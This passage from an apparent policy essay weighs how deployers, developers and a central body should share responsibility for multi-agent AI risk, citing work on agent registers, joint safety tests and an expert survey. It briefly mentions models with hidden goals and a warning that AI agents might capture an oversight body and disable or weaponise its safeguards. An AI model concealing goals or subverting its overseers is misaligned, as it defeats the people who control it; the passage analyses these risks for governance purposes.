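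If the risk is ordinary, regulators, marketplaces and deployers can do most of the work of managing it. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, compare agents with merchant ships, which cross jurisdictions safely because they broadcast their identity and follow common rules. They want registers of AI models, IDs for AI systems and a central place to report incidents. The Knight Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI and leave systemic risks to others. That seems sensible, since a shop can cap its agent's spending but can't watch the whole market.

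If the problem is distinct, developers have to lead, because normally only they can retrain their models. No developer can check the others, so Hammond and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, help coordinate joint safety tests. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale AI harms by Critch and Stuart Russell, has a separate category for harms from technology with so many scattered creators that nobody is uniquely accountable. Such harms would probably go unaddressed if they were left to whichever developer felt responsible.

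Experts seem to favour a combination. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, participants gave primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study adds that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This argument is convincing when the models have a hidden goal, but less so for the battery order, which a deployer could have stopped with one sensible limit.

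The mixed view would tie each party's duties to what the agents can do. Deployers and marketplaces could be responsible for agents that people can reliably stop. Developers would have to produce evidence about more capable agents' goals, and about how they behave with other companies' models, before releasing them. A central body would need the power to enforce this. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful company, or eventually the agents themselves, might capture that body and disable its safeguards or use them as weapons.
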